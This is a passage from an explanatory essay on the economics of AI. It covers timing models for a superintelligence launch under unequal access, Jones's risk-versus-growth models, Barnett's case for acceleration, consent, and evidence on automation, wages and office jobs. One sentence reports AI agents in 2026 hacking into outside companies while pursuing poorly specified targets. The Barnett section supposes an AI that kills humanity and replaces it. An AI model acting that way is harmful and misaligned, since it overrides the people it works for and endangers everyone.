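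Suppose only a fifth of people get the treatment and everyone else still has 40 years left. If treatment gives 1,400 years, average life expectancy after a successful launch is 0.2 × 1,400 + 0.8 × 40, or 312 years. Launching would then raise the average as long as the risk of failure is below 1 − 40/312, or about 87 per cent. If treatment gives only 60 years, the average after a successful launch is 44 years, and the risk must be below about 9 per cent.

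| Share of people treated | Threshold if treatment gives 1,400 years | Threshold if treatment gives 60 years |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 97% | 33% |
| Half | 94% | 20% |
| One fifth | 87% | 9% |
| One in a hundred | 25% | 0.5% |
| Nobody | 0% | 0% |

The 87 per cent threshold is not far below 97, but it describes an average that almost nobody experiences. If a launch carries a 50 per cent risk and people already know who will get the 1,400 years, average life expectancy rises from 40 years to 156. It rises to 700 years for the fortunate fifth but falls to 20 for everyone else. People sure to be left out have 40 years ahead even if all goes well, so they gain nothing by accepting any risk.

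If nobody knows who will be treated and everyone has the same one-in-five chance, the 87 per cent threshold applies to everyone. But the threshold would be different for a poor person who doubts they will ever be able to afford the treatment than for a rich person who expects to buy it.

Unequal access can also reverse the prioritarian argument. Suppose a poor person has 30 years left, a rich person has 45, and a treatment would add 20 years to either life. If both are sure to get it, the poor person should accept a risk of up to 40 per cent and the rich person up to 31 per cent. If the poor person has only a 5 per cent chance of treatment and the rich person has a 90 per cent chance, those limits fall to 3 per cent and 29 per cent, so the poor person has the stronger reason for caution despite having fewer years left. This example does not establish how fast new treatments would reach poor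 countries.

One reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* raised the same problem by imagining that only the world's 3,000 billionaires lived for 1,400 years. That would add less than five hours to average life expectancy.

People who miss out on the treatment might still benefit in other ways. If cheaper goods made their remaining years 25 per cent better, they could reasonably accept a risk of up to 20 per cent. Delay helps them only if safety research lowers the risk in the meantime, or if governments use the time to arrange wider treatment.

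### How much risk is growth worth?

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how much extinction risk a society should accept in exchange for faster growth. In his first model, AI raises consumption by 10 per cent a year and has a 1 per cent chance each year of killing everyone. He says the risk figure is made up, and he chose the growth figure to give AI the benefit of the doubt.

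Jones values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year. A 1 per cent yearly risk of extinction is therefore as bad as losing 6 per cent of consumption. Since AI adds 10 per cent to consumption, society should continue with it. If the yearly risk were 2 per cent, it would be as bad as losing 12 per cent, and society should stop immediately.

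As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so at some point they should stop using the AI. How soon depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists describe with a coefficient of risk aversion. With a coefficient of 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, and society should use the AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. With a coefficient of 2, it should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up by 57 per cent and a total extinction risk of 4 per cent.

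In a second model, adopting the AI carries a one-time risk of extinction. With a risk-aversion coefficient of 2, society should accept a risk of up to 5 per cent in exchange for growth of 10 per cent a year. Even infinite consumption would justify a risk of only 7 per cent, because the well-being people get from consumption has an upper limit in this model. But if AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk at 10 per cent growth rises to 29 per cent, because longer lives do not lose their value as people get richer. The case for taking large risks in this model therefore comes mainly from medicine, except in the least risk-averse societies.

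Jones points out that poor people should be more willing to gamble on AI, because extra consumption is worth more to them. But in his models, everyone's consumption grows at the same rate. By his rule, an average American who faces a 1 per cent yearly risk should want the AI to continue only if her consumption grows by more than 6 per cent a year. With a risk-aversion coefficient of 1, someone who consumes a tenth as much would need growth of about 3.7 per cent. If AI makes the economy boom but doesn't raise that person's income, she bears the risk and gains nothing.

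### Barnett's case for acceleration

Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of an AI start-up, supports acceleration outright, mainly because he expects AI to benefit billions of people alive now through faster medical progress, greater prosperity and a wider variety of products. He cares about future generations too, but doubts that anyone can predict how a policy will affect them. He points out that experts disagree about what effects a housing policy will have in twenty years, and that nobody would start a devastating war because of benefits calculated for the next billion years.

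Many safety advocates answer that extinction is a special case, because it would prevent every future generation from existing. Barnett accepts this for an asteroid that destroys all complex life. But he argues that an AI that killed humanity would presumably survive and might build its own civilisation, so intelligent life from Earth could still have a future. He calls this a catastrophe of replacement. It would be terrible for the eight billion people alive today, but he thinks their deaths should be weighed against the lives that AI could save, since an AI capable of killing everyone would also be capable of curing ageing.

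Barnett would accept a year's delay if it reduced the risk of extinction by 10 percentage points, but not a decade's delay for 1 point. Both judgments are consistent with simple arithmetic. With eight billion people alive, 10 points of risk equal 800 million expected deaths, far more than the 62 million people who die in a year. One point equals 80 million, against about 620 million deaths in a decade, which Barnett puts at nearly a billion. The break-even point is a risk reduction of about 0.8 points for each year of delay, assuming that AI would have saved everyone who died. If only a fifth of them would have received treatment, a decade's delay would lead to 124 million deaths, which is much closer to the 80 million.

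Most safety advocates who want a delay think it would reduce the risk by more than that. Barnett thinks the risk is very low and that delay would hardly lower it. He argues that aeroplanes, lifts and anaesthesia became safer because people used them widely, saw what went wrong and fixed it. He expects AI to improve in the same way and says current models already behave well in most conversations. The comparison works for mistakes that people survive, such as plane crashes, but nobody would be left to learn from an extinction.

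Barnett also rejects the idea of speeding up medical AI while holding back general models. More medical research in 1925 would not have given hospitals MRI scanners, he says, because the machines also needed other industries, such as large-scale production of liquid helium. He expects cures for ageing and cancer to require the same broad progress, and so AI that can do many kinds of work, which would mean that the most useful systems are also the most dangerous.

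### People who may never be born

From an impersonal point of view, delay looks much less harmful, since people born after it lose little, while extinction would prevent them from being born. Bostrom argued in 2003 that even a very long delay could be worthwhile if it made extinction less likely.

Jones finds that if AI brings only wealth, the acceptable risk falls towards zero as society gives the future more weight. The exception is when AI also halves the death rate. The acceptable risk can then rise above 90 per cent, because every later generation lives longer too. This result depends on comparing AI with never using it, and on assuming that death rates would otherwise never improve. If society could adopt the same AI safely twenty years later, later generations would get nearly all the benefit without taking that risk.

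Several replies to Bostrom in the forum discussion concern future generations. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, objected that by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have staked humanity's survival on a slim chance of immortality. Bostrom answered that governments already spend far more on their current citizens than on people not yet conceived. Habryka agreed that governments care less about future people, but said that almost any politician would be horrified if everyone became infertile, even if everyone alive lived happily. A supporter of acceleration cited a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which people did not regard human extinction as uniquely bad when asked about it directly.

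The AI researcher Jan Kulveit made a different objection, which does not depend on possible people having interests. Many people alive today want their children to be happy and the world to continue, and counting only their years of life leaves out these wishes. Bostrom replied that concern for children favours delay while concern for ageing parents favours speed, so the two may roughly cancel. He conceded that the wish for the world to continue would need a separate analysis.

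That wish could change the result a great deal. One reader rebuilt Bostrom's model and assumed that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. With a risk that starts at 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, the best delay rose from eight months to 11 years. Life expectancy fell from 1,120 years to 1,008, and the risk at launch fell from about 19 per cent to about 6. People who expect to live for a thousand years can greatly improve humanity's chances by giving up a modest share of that time. But the loss would be uneven, because about a quarter of the people alive at the start would die during those 11 years.

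A model that counts only individual chances of survival also gives equal weight to a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies and the certain death of 10 per cent of people. Jones acknowledges that many people regard extinction as worse and says this could justify accepting less risk.

### Consent to a shared risk

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström criticises Bostrom for not mentioning consent. A heart patient can decide whether to have the operation, but nobody can opt out of a risk of extinction. Häggström thinks a solid majority of the world's population should give informed consent before anyone builds superintelligence. He does not require everyone to agree, since that would amount to a ban.

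Häggström also doubts that most people want what Bostrom's models assume they want. If asked what risk of dying in an AI catastrophe they would accept for the chance to live to 1,000, he expects they would find the question absurd and would not name even 1 per cent. Bostrom says that his models do not by themselves support any policy. Häggström replies that a writer is still responsible for choosing which calculations to publish first.

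*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) reports that 64 per cent of Americans think nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. This number comes from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for that position, though a Reuters/Ipsos poll supported the finding. The figure does not show how many would change their minds if they believed a delay would make them or their parents miss out on a cure.

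Delay also affects people without their consent. A supporter of acceleration in the forum discussion argued that if a government stopped AI companies from developing a cure in time to save him, it would have harmed him, much as if someone had held a surgeon at gunpoint. An opponent replied that the disease would be to blame, because people have no right to a cure that nobody has discovered yet. People who agree with the opponent will demand much stronger reasons for imposing a risk of extinction than for delaying a benefit, while those who care only about how many people die will treat the two alike.

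Access to treatment also affects whether people would consent to a risky AI launch. A dying patient who is sure to be treated may have good reason to vote for it, but a neighbour who is sure to be left out has none, unless the launch would improve her life in some other way. She might agree if she had a promise of treatment that she could rely on.

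## Will the gains from automation spread without deliberate policy?

Market optimists think most people will share in the gains from AI even if no one promises them a share, because competition lowers prices and growing businesses need workers. Automation has sometimes worked that way, but at other times it has made a country richer for decades without raising the pay of the workers it affected.

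Automation helped and then hurt the cotton weavers of early industrial Britain. Inventors mechanised spinning first, which made yarn cheap. Handloom weavers benefited, because merchants still needed them to turn the yarn into cloth. Then factories installed power looms, which did the weavers' own work, and the weavers' wages and working conditions deteriorated, as the MIT Stone Center (2026) recounts.

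### How gains spread

Lower prices are the most direct way for the gains to spread. Suppose a translation agency uses AI to halve its costs. If its rivals can buy the same AI, one of them will cut its price to win customers, and the others will have to follow until most of the saving has gone to customers, whose wages then buy more even if nobody gets a raise. But if only one agency has the AI, it can charge slightly less than its rivals and keep nearly all the saving as profit.

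Automation can also raise demand for work that machines cannot do. When one step of a process becomes cheap, customers often buy more of the product, and firms need more people for the other steps. Economists call such work a complement to the machine. Radiology is a recent example. Some AI experts thought hospitals should stop training radiologists, but demand for them has grown since 2016, because a full diagnosis also takes social and practical judgment. Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, who shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics, give this example in their book *Power and Progress*, which the economist Joshua Gans reviews in *Are Acemoglu and Johnson right about AI?*

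Finally, machines can create new kinds of work. When factories adopted electricity, engineers and managers redesigned production around it and created specialised jobs such as welding and punching. Larger factories needed more clerks and administrators, and shops and wholesalers needed people to sell the extra goods.

### How gains concentrate

The same machines can leave some workers much worse off. A displaced worker loses her wage and often the value of skills she spent years learning. She then competes for the remaining jobs, which can hold down pay in those jobs too. If firms spend less on wages and more on machines, labour's share of income falls.

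With AI, much of that money goes to the owners of chips and models. Training a model is expensive but serving one more customer costs little, so large developers have an advantage over small ones. Zeytoon-Nejad (2026) argues in *AI and the Economy* that such economies of scale may concentrate markets in a few dominant firms. Chip makers can also charge high prices while chips are scarce, capturing part of the saving that competition would otherwise pass on to consumers.

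Automation affects people's savings as well as their wages. Moll, Rachel and Restrepo (2019) developed a theory in which automation raises the return on wealth, so people who already own a lot pull further ahead of people who live on their pay.

*The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026) describes three views of whether AI will hollow out jobs, reshape them gradually or create new ones. It points out that AI could do all three at once.

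### Two conditions for shared prosperity

In *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, Acemoglu and Johnson (2024) set out two conditions for automation to benefit workers. First, it must come with new tasks that make workers more valuable to employers, or with enough extra hiring in complementary industries. Second, workers must be able to push for their share of the gains.

The first condition concerns the marginal productivity of labour, the output one more worker would add. It can fall while average productivity rises. Suppose 100 people in a factory make 1,000 shirts a day, and new machines let 20 people make the same number. Output per worker rises from 10 shirts to 50. But if the machines need only 20 operators and the factory cannot sell more shirts, a twenty-first worker would add nothing. The owner has no reason to hire her, or to raise the pay of the 20 who remain when 80 former colleagues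 want their jobs.

The second condition matters because an employer who earns more from each worker does not have to raise wages. Workers can demand a share through unions and elections, or by threatening to leave for another job. Gene Sperling, who advised three US presidents on the economy, argues that governments should aim for full employment because "tighter job markets give workers options".

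The British economist David Ricardo at first believed that machines would necessarily benefit workers, but he changed his mind after seeing weavers' wages and living standards collapse. Cotton textiles became one of Britain's largest industries, yet Acemoglu and Johnson report that cotton weavers' inflation-adjusted wages did not rise for decades.

One occupation's history refutes the claim that fast growth in an industry soon raises the pay of everyone who works in it. It cannot establish what happened to all workers, some of whom lost nothing and bought cheaper cloth.

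The history of electricity suggests that new tasks may not be enough to spread the gains either. According to Gans's summary of *Power and Progress*, the first four decades of the twentieth century were not great for American workers, even though factories created many new jobs. The gains spread widely only after the Second World War, when unions were strong. In the 1970s and 1980s, politics turned against unions and the creation of new tasks slowed. Because both changes happened at about the same time, this history cannot show which mattered more. The MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative, which promotes Acemoglu and Johnson's research, says that automation since 1980 has reduced real wages for the workers it affected.

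### How fast output would have to grow

The further the labour share falls, the more growth workers need to avoid losing income. If AI raises a country's output from 100 units to 150 while the labour share falls from 60 per cent to 35, workers' income falls from 60 units to 52.5. Owners' income rises from 40 units to 97.5, so they receive the whole 50-unit increase in output and another 7.5 units that used to go to workers.

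Workers break even when the labour share is 60 divided by 150, or 40 per cent. In general, the break-even share is the old labour share divided by the factor by which output grows.

If these figures are in real terms, they already include falling prices, so a market optimist cannot count cheaper goods again to offset the lost 7.5. Workers could still gain more than the figures show if they spend more than other people on the things that become cheap, or if official statistics miss some benefits, such as free medical advice from a chatbot.

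AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) cites predictions that AI will add between 0.1 and 30 per cent to annual growth over a decade. Acemoglu's estimate is close to the bottom of that range. According to Lichtenberg's *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse* (2026), he expects firms to find it profitable to automate about 5 per cent of tasks and productivity to rise by about 0.55 per cent over the whole decade. The table applies the break-even rule to these forecasts, ignoring other sources of growth.

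| Growth in output due to AI over ten years | Output, starting from 100 | Labour share at which workers break even |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55% in total | 100.55 | 59.7% |
| 50% in total | 150 | 40% |
| 100% in total | 200 | 30% |
| 30% every year | 1,379 | 4.4% |

If Acemoglu is right about productivity, a fall of a third of a percentage point in labour's share of income would cancel workers' gains. If growth is explosive, workers could lose more than nine-tenths of that share and still earn more in total. People who expect slow growth therefore have more reason to worry about how income is divided, at least if the aim is to stop workers' incomes falling. But total labour income can rise while many workers lose all their earnings, because a few highly paid workers may receive most of it.

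### The optimists' reply to Acemoglu and Johnson

Acemoglu and Johnson fear "so-so automation", their term for machines that replace workers but are barely better than them. Their example is self-checkout tills that work badly and do not improve the service. Suppose a machine does a job for 2 per cent less than a worker's wage. The worker loses the whole wage, while customers and owners gain only that 2 per cent to spend on hiring someone else. If the machine costs 80 per cent less, the worker still loses the job, but prices can fall much further, and people have much more money to spend on other things that workers produce.

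Gans thinks AI will rarely be so-so. It is hard to adopt because firms have to reorganise work around it, so they adopt it only when they expect large benefits. When *Power and Progress* was new, he could already point to coding tools that had made programmers up to 50 per cent more productive. AI companies have since begun automating their own research, which supports him on this point.

He also rejects the idea that employers will often give up workers' experience to save money in the short term. He has seen no evidence that businesses adopt AI this way, and he uses Acemoglu and Johnson's own example of radiologists against them. If experienced staff are worth more than their pay, an employer who replaces them will lose business to one who keeps them.

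The case that the gains will spread without deliberate policy is strong when combined with the history of wages. Workers in rich countries have long received most of national income, despite repeated waves of automation. Machines that do one task extremely well make the remaining human tasks scarcer and more valuable. Competition lowers prices without any official deciding who deserves the gains. Nobody has to predict the new jobs, just as nobody planned the ones that electricity created.

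The case that gains will spread without deliberate policy is weaker on bargaining power. Gans responds to Acemoglu and Johnson's claim that AI will produce little and destroy expertise. But even if machines are very productive, workers could still be unable to demand more pay. Gans partly accepts this concern, saying he remains worried that power is too unevenly distributed for good choices about technology.

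The two sides also disagree about whether companies can choose how they automate. Businesses often say they must automate to stay competitive. Acemoglu and Johnson reply that companies in countries where workers have more power make different choices and still compete internationally, an argument Gans finds compelling. Acemoglu (2026) argues in *Automation Led to Economic Misery. AI Doesn't Have To* that AI need not increase inequality if society redirects it towards "pro-worker AI", which helps people do their jobs or take on new ones.

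### Acemoglu and Gans in October 2026

Acemoglu and Gans argued about AI directly in the autumn of 2026. Acemoglu posted seven questions on Twitter, one a day, and Gans replied to each. *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans 2026) reprints the questions with his answers.

Acemoglu asked whether the problem with AI is superintelligence or "distorted intelligence". He suspects that the agents that hacked into outside companies in 2026 were pursuing targets their developers could not fully specify. Gans says Acemoglu wants to restrict where people can use AI and would treat it more like a dangerous pathogen than an everyday tool.

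Gans objects that this would slow discovery and leave experiments "in the hands of the few". He says that under such rules most people would never have heard of AI, and start-ups would have had no chance. He acknowledges a personal interest, since the rules would probably forbid his own AI start-up's product. He would rather deal with harms after they appear, as people have learned to do with each other's faults.

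His objection also applies to jobs. If firms discover new tasks by experimenting, restrictions that prevent the experiments could also prevent the new tasks, which Acemoglu and Johnson say workers need most. The effect depends largely on how broad the restrictions are. A rule that keeps AI agents away from power stations would prevent few new occupations, while a rule that keeps AI out of offices and schools could prevent many.

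Acemoglu is more concerned about who conducts the experiments. He writes that the interests of AI leaders differ from those of American workers and people in the developing world. Gans agrees that humans always choose a model's training objective and that AI companies impose their choices on everyone else, but he thinks people usually do not mind.

In his second question, Acemoglu argued that voters should decide the direction of a technology that could transform their jobs and lives. He listed reasons people give for leaving that decision to experts: politics is too polarised, AI is too complicated, competition keeps companies in check, and today's AI leaders are ethical enough to trust. He found many of these unconvincing.

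Gans's approach of waiting for harm and then responding is more plausible for unemployment than for catastrophes, because a government can help workers after they lose their jobs. It works less well if those workers lose the political influence they would need to get that help.

### If AI can do nearly all work

Gans and Acemoglu both discuss economies that still need a lot of human work. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (December 2025), the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel consider an economy that does not, and argue that AI could make income inequality far more extreme than it has ever been.

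Trammell and Patel start from the French economist Thomas Piketty's 2013 argument that inequality tends to grow without limit because the rich save more and earn higher returns on their investments. They think he was wrong about the past, because capital, such as tools and buildings, has needed workers to use it. As owners accumulate more hammers, each extra hammer becomes less useful and workers' labor becomes more valuable. Returns on capital fall and wages rise, which limits inequality.

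Whether this happens depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily firms can replace labour with capital. Extra capital raises the labour share if the elasticity is below 1, when labour and capital are gross complements, and lowers it if the elasticity is above 1, when they are gross substitutes. The table shows the difference for an invented economy in which capital doubles while the number of workers stays the same.

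| | Total income | Owners' income | Workers' income | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 40 | 60 | 60% |
| Capital doubles, elasticity 0.5 | 125 | 31 | 94 | 75% |
| Capital doubles, elasticity 2 | 136 | 66 | 70 | 51% |

In this example, if capital and labour are complements, owners have less income than before despite having twice as much capital. If the two are substitutes, owners receive most of the gain, although workers still earn more than they did.

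Trammell and Patel offer evidence that capital and labour have been complements so far. Capital's share of income in rich countries has stayed between 20 and 40 per cent. Inventors mostly try to save labour, which suggests that labour is the scarce input. A review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies found that capital does not easily replace labour, at least in the United States.

They expect that to change once robots and computers can do nearly everything. A robot could then operate the hammer, so owners could keep adding machines without running out of workers. Eventually, almost all income would go to capital. Wages need not fall to zero, but a worker could not charge more than it costs to have a machine do the same job. If that cost fell below today's wages, her pay would fall too, although cheap machines would also make many goods cheaper.

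Income would then depend on what people own. Economists often measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. If everyone's wealth consisted of the same mix of assets, the Gini coefficient for income would rise to about 0.75 as capital's share of income approached 100 per cent.

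Richer and poorer Americans hold different kinds of assets. The poorer half hold about half of their wealth in property, mostly their own homes, and an ordinary house contributes nothing to a robot factory. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth at all, and 42 per cent owned no shares in 2022. The Gini coefficient for publicly traded shares is well over 0.9. Trammell and Patel therefore suggest that the Gini coefficient for income could reach, say, 0.95. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

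Inequality could keep rising after that. If one family's wealth grows by 5 per cent a year and another's by 3 per cent, the ratio between their fortunes grows 2.6-fold in fifty years. The rich can buy into fast-growing private companies that small investors cannot. Private firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8 per cent in 2000 to 19 per cent now. Trammell and Patel acknowledge that AI might help small savers pool their money and get better returns, but they doubt this would close the gap. They conclude that a steep, worldwide tax on capital would be essentially the only way to contain inequality.

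### Objections to Trammell and Patel

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) separates the prediction that the labour share will fall to zero from the conclusion that only a global capital tax could prevent extreme inequality. He found the argument hard to follow because it also involves how quickly equipment wears out, who really pays a tax and whether countries can cooperate. The conclusion does not follow from the prediction alone. If every citizen owned an equal part of the machines, incomes could still be equal with a labour share of zero.

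Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, doubts that property law would survive AI as powerful as Trammell and Patel imagine. According to Slashdot's *Stratechery Pushes Back on AI Capital Dystopia Predictions*, he considers a catastrophe caused by AI more likely than a few people peacefully owning everything. His objection gives little reason to expect shared gains, but it shows that forecasts about inequality and safety are connected, because shares in an AI company are worth something only if people can still control what the company owns.

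Thompson also points out that most people once worked on farms and that their descendants found new work that others valued. Machines, however, could not do that new work. If AI could do every job as well as a person, the comparison would hold only for work that customers want a human to do, such as performing live music or caring for a child.

Such work might do much to support workers' incomes. If output grew tenfold, a labour share of 6 per cent would keep workers' total income where it was, so people would have to spend only a small part of their income on human services. If they wanted more human contact as they grew richer, the labour share might stay well above 6 per cent. Trammell and Patel accept that if some important goods and services continue to need labour, demand for it could soar and the labour share could even rise. The disagreement is largely about whether AI will remove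 that need and what customers will still want from people.

In *Dos Capital*, Zvi Mowshowitz complains that economic debates about AI repeat themselves because participants don't state their main assumptions. In this debate, someone who imagines AI as a better tool and someone who imagines it replacing every worker can both reason correctly and reach opposite conclusions about wages.

### The missing office jobs

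The US economy is far from fully automated, but office employment has already changed. In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo, published *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*. They estimate that the country has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than if growth had continued at its pre-pandemic pace. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) gives the actual number of these jobs as about 31.9 million, compared with 33.4 million on the trend from 2005 to 2019.

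White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers say this is because companies are hiring fewer white-collar workers, rather than laying them off. That would hurt young people most, because many of them don't have a job yet.

The researchers also found that in industries that use AI widely, the share of job adverts for entry-level positions in the year to June 2026 was 3 to 8 per cent below its average since 2021. Across the broader economy, the share hardly changed. This is better evidence about AI than the 1.5 million figure, because a general slowdown should affect entry-level hiring in other industries too. It is still not conclusive, because technology companies, which use a lot of AI, also hired heavily during the pandemic and suffered when interest rates rose.

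The timing suggests that AI did not start the decline in office employment. Finance, insurance, information, and professional and business services together employ about a fifth of American workers. Employment in these sectors peaked in November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT, and companies could not have reorganised around it immediately. By February 2026, employment in these sectors had fallen by 1.9 per cent, while other private employment had grown by 4.1 per cent, according to Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026). The Burning Glass Institute's *Rough time for office workers* (2026) attributes the fall to earlier over-hiring and streamlining as well as to automation, including AI.

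The estimate of 1.5 million missing jobs may be too high if the labour force is growing more slowly than the old trend implied. The American Action Forum's *The Mystery of the Missing Workers* attributes low rates of both hiring and dismissal to low fertility, reduced immigration and deportations. But a general shortage of workers does not easily explain why office employment shrank while other employment grew.

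The overall labour market remained steady. Gould (2026), in *Economic Indicators JOLTS analysis*, found that job openings, hiring and resignations rose slightly in September 2026 and layoffs fell, although new entrants still had difficulty finding work. That month The Wall Street Journal called the job market for Americans without college degrees one of the best in years, and The Economist announced an AI jobs boom, according to headlines collected in the Burning Glass Institute's *In the news*. Market optimists would expect this strong demand for manual workers if AI makes office work cheaper, but it may also come from a shortage of immigrant workers.

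### Productivity, wages and profits

The industries that have lost office jobs account for more than 40 per cent of US output, and they have continued to increase their output with fewer people. Gad Levanon, the Burning Glass Institute's chief economist, argues that they have driven a surge in productivity across the economy. But companies also raise their output per worker when they dismiss surplus staff they hired during the pandemic, so the figures do not show how much of the surge comes from AI.

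Sania Edlich and Torsten Slok of the investment firm Apollo examined whether AI affects pay by comparing occupations that use it a lot with those that use it less. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (2026) measures use from records of what people do with Anthropic's Claude, while earlier researchers had mostly estimated which jobs AI could do in theory. The paper's data cover 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025.

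The study used difference-in-differences. Suppose that real pay growth has slowed from 2 per cent a year to 1 per cent in occupations that use AI heavily, and from 2 per cent to 1.5 per cent in other occupations. The method subtracts the second slowdown from the first and attributes the remaining half a percentage point to AI. This works only if pay in the two groups would have changed in the same way without AI.

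Edlich and Slok found that real wage growth after 2023 was 6.7 per cent lower in the high-use occupations, with no detectable effect on employment. The decline was 10.7 per cent for the lowest-paid quarter of workers and 24.3 per cent for service workers, while top earners had no significant change. They estimate that 5.8 million workers lose a total of $28 billion a year, or about $4,800 each.

If AI caused this, even people who keep their jobs are not sharing the gains evenly. But low-paid workers received unusually large raises just after the pandemic, and a return to normal could look like an effect of AI. Claude's records are also an imperfect measure of adoption, since many companies use other models, and someone who asks Claude for help with accounting may not be an accountant.

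Edlich and Slok infer that companies are keeping the productivity gains by holding down pay. Data on occupations cannot show whether those gains went to a firm's owners or to its customers through lower prices. A direct test would track productivity, wages and profits at the same firms before and after they adopted AI.

Edlich and Slok's finding of lower pay growth without job losses can be compatible with the Burning Glass report, despite the apparent conflict. They compare occupations with each other, while the 1.5 million figure compares all white-collar work with its own past. If hiring slowed in high-use and low-use occupations alike, their method would not detect the slowdown.

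New jobs are also harder to count than lost ones. Brookings' *Traditional labor market data isn’t keeping up with jobs* warns that work created by new technologies can be hard to capture in standard statistics. The data may therefore show the loss of a clerical job promptly but take years to include the occupation that replaces it.

The consultancy McKinsey expects the United States to create more jobs over the next decade than automation replaces. But Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Workforce in motion* that about 11 million workers may have to leave declining occupations. More than 70 per cent of the declining employment is in the lowest-paid two-fifths of jobs, while about 60 per cent of the growing employment is in the best-paid two-fifths. About 85 per cent of the growing jobs require a credential or certificate.

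Only about one worker in seven could move to another job with little or no retraining. An office clerk whose job disappears may therefore be unable to fill any of their country's many vacancies for nurses and construction managers. Ramírez and colleagues' estimate ranges from 6 million to 16 million workers, depending partly on how quickly employers adopt automation.

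## Would slower AI progress protect workers or withhold gains from them?

At firms that use only a small part of what existing AI models can do, a pause in developing more capable models could last for years before workers noticed any difference. To protect those workers' jobs, a government would have to slow the adoption of existing AI, a separate policy with different drawbacks.

### A two-year freeze

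Suppose models can do 40 per cent of the tasks in an office, firms use them for 10 per cent, and use grows by 5 percentage points a year. If all frontier development stops for two years, use still rises to 20 per cent, as it would have without the freeze. During those years the freeze neither saves office jobs nor withholds gains from office work. Even a permanent halt would make no difference for six years, until use reached 40 per cent.

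In software, where programmers take up new models quickly, a freeze would matter within months. Suppose models can do 60 per cent of programming tasks and firms use them for 55 per cent. If the share models can do rises by 10 points a year and use stays 5 points behind, firms will use AI for 75 per cent of tasks in two years. Under a freeze, use would stop at 60 per cent. Programmers would keep the 15 per cent of tasks that they would otherwise have handed over to AI, and customers would wait longer for cheaper software.

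| | Office: models can do | Office: firms use | Software: models can do | Software: firms use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 40% | 10% | 60% | 55% |
| In two years, no freeze | 60% | 20% | 80% | 75% |
| In two years, freeze | 40% | 20% | 60% | 60% |

A tax on AI use would have the opposite effect. If it halved the growth of AI use in the office, firms would use AI for 15 per cent of tasks after two years instead of 20, while the frontier would still reach 60 per cent.

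The example is too simple because better models are often easier to adopt. A hospital that rejects a model with a 5 per cent error rate may buy its successor with a 1 per cent rate, so a freeze would also slow adoption in some workplaces. A freeze might also lead some employers to resume hiring if they had stopped because they expected much better models next year.

Supporters of pacing could easily promise workers too much. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, warns that as long as nobody knows what pacing means, its supporters will claim benefits that would not appear. Protection for most office workers may be one of them. The blog post *We Should Slow Down* (2026) backs pacing because society needs time to adapt and because competition and debt push the leading companies to hurry. That argument is good for programmers or for defences against cyberattacks, but weaker for an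 office still six years behind the frontier.

*Basic argument*, a post on LessWrong, starts from the same gap between the frontier and the economy. It argues that an economy can adapt to new technology only up to a maximum rate, and that AI growth beyond this rate brings risks and costs but generally no benefit. In the office example, raising the frontier from 40 to 60 per cent adds nothing within two years, but the unused capabilities don't displace anyone either. If the argument is right, the economy loses little from a slower frontier, but any benefit has to come mainly from fewer accidents and catastrophes rather than from saved jobs. The argument also leaves out uses that don't require the whole economy to adapt. One laboratory with a better model might find a drug while most offices were still learning to use the old one.

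### The case for slower adoption

Economists who want to slow automation mostly argue that displaced workers need time to move to other jobs. *Too fast to adjust* (Levy Yeyati, 2026) compares two economies that end up automating the same work. Adoption takes 14.6 years to go from 10 to 90 per cent of its final level in one economy and 4.4 years in the other.

Displaced workers have to retrain, and there are only so many teachers, courses and training places. Levy Yeyati describes the bottleneck with a formula for the number of people who finish retraining each year:

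Z × (1 − e^(−ρU/Z))

Here U is the number of people in the queue, Z is the most people the system can handle in a year, and ρ is the yearly rate at which people finish when there is no crowding. Suppose Z is 100,000 and ρ is 0.5. With 20,000 people in the queue, about 9,500 finish in a year, or nearly half. With 400,000, about 86,000 finish, or 22 per cent. With a million, about 99,000 finish, or 10 per cent, and the average wait is very long.

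Some displaced workers leave the labour force, for example by retiring early or claiming disability benefits. In the main scenario, the training system can handle about 2.6 per cent of the workforce a year, which is also the peak rate of displacement on the slow path. On the fast path, displacement peaks at about 8.7 per cent a year, and the share of displaced workers who leave the labour force for good rises from 8 per cent to 26 per cent. Those who retrain enter their new occupations at about the same time, which temporarily lowers wages there.

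A firm that replaces a worker also makes everyone else in the queue wait longer. Levy Yeyati estimates that one extra displacement at the peak costs the others 1.29 years of average earnings. The firm does not pay this cost, so it may automate earlier than is best for society.

How much workers have saved also matters. In *Inefficient Automation*, the economists Martin Beraja and Nathan Zorzi argue that firms automate too fast when displaced workers find new jobs slowly and cannot borrow enough to live on in the meantime. Higher income in ten years doesn't help someone who cannot pay this month's rent. They recommend slowing automation while workers adjust, but not preventing it in the long run, and their case holds even without a goal of redistributing income.

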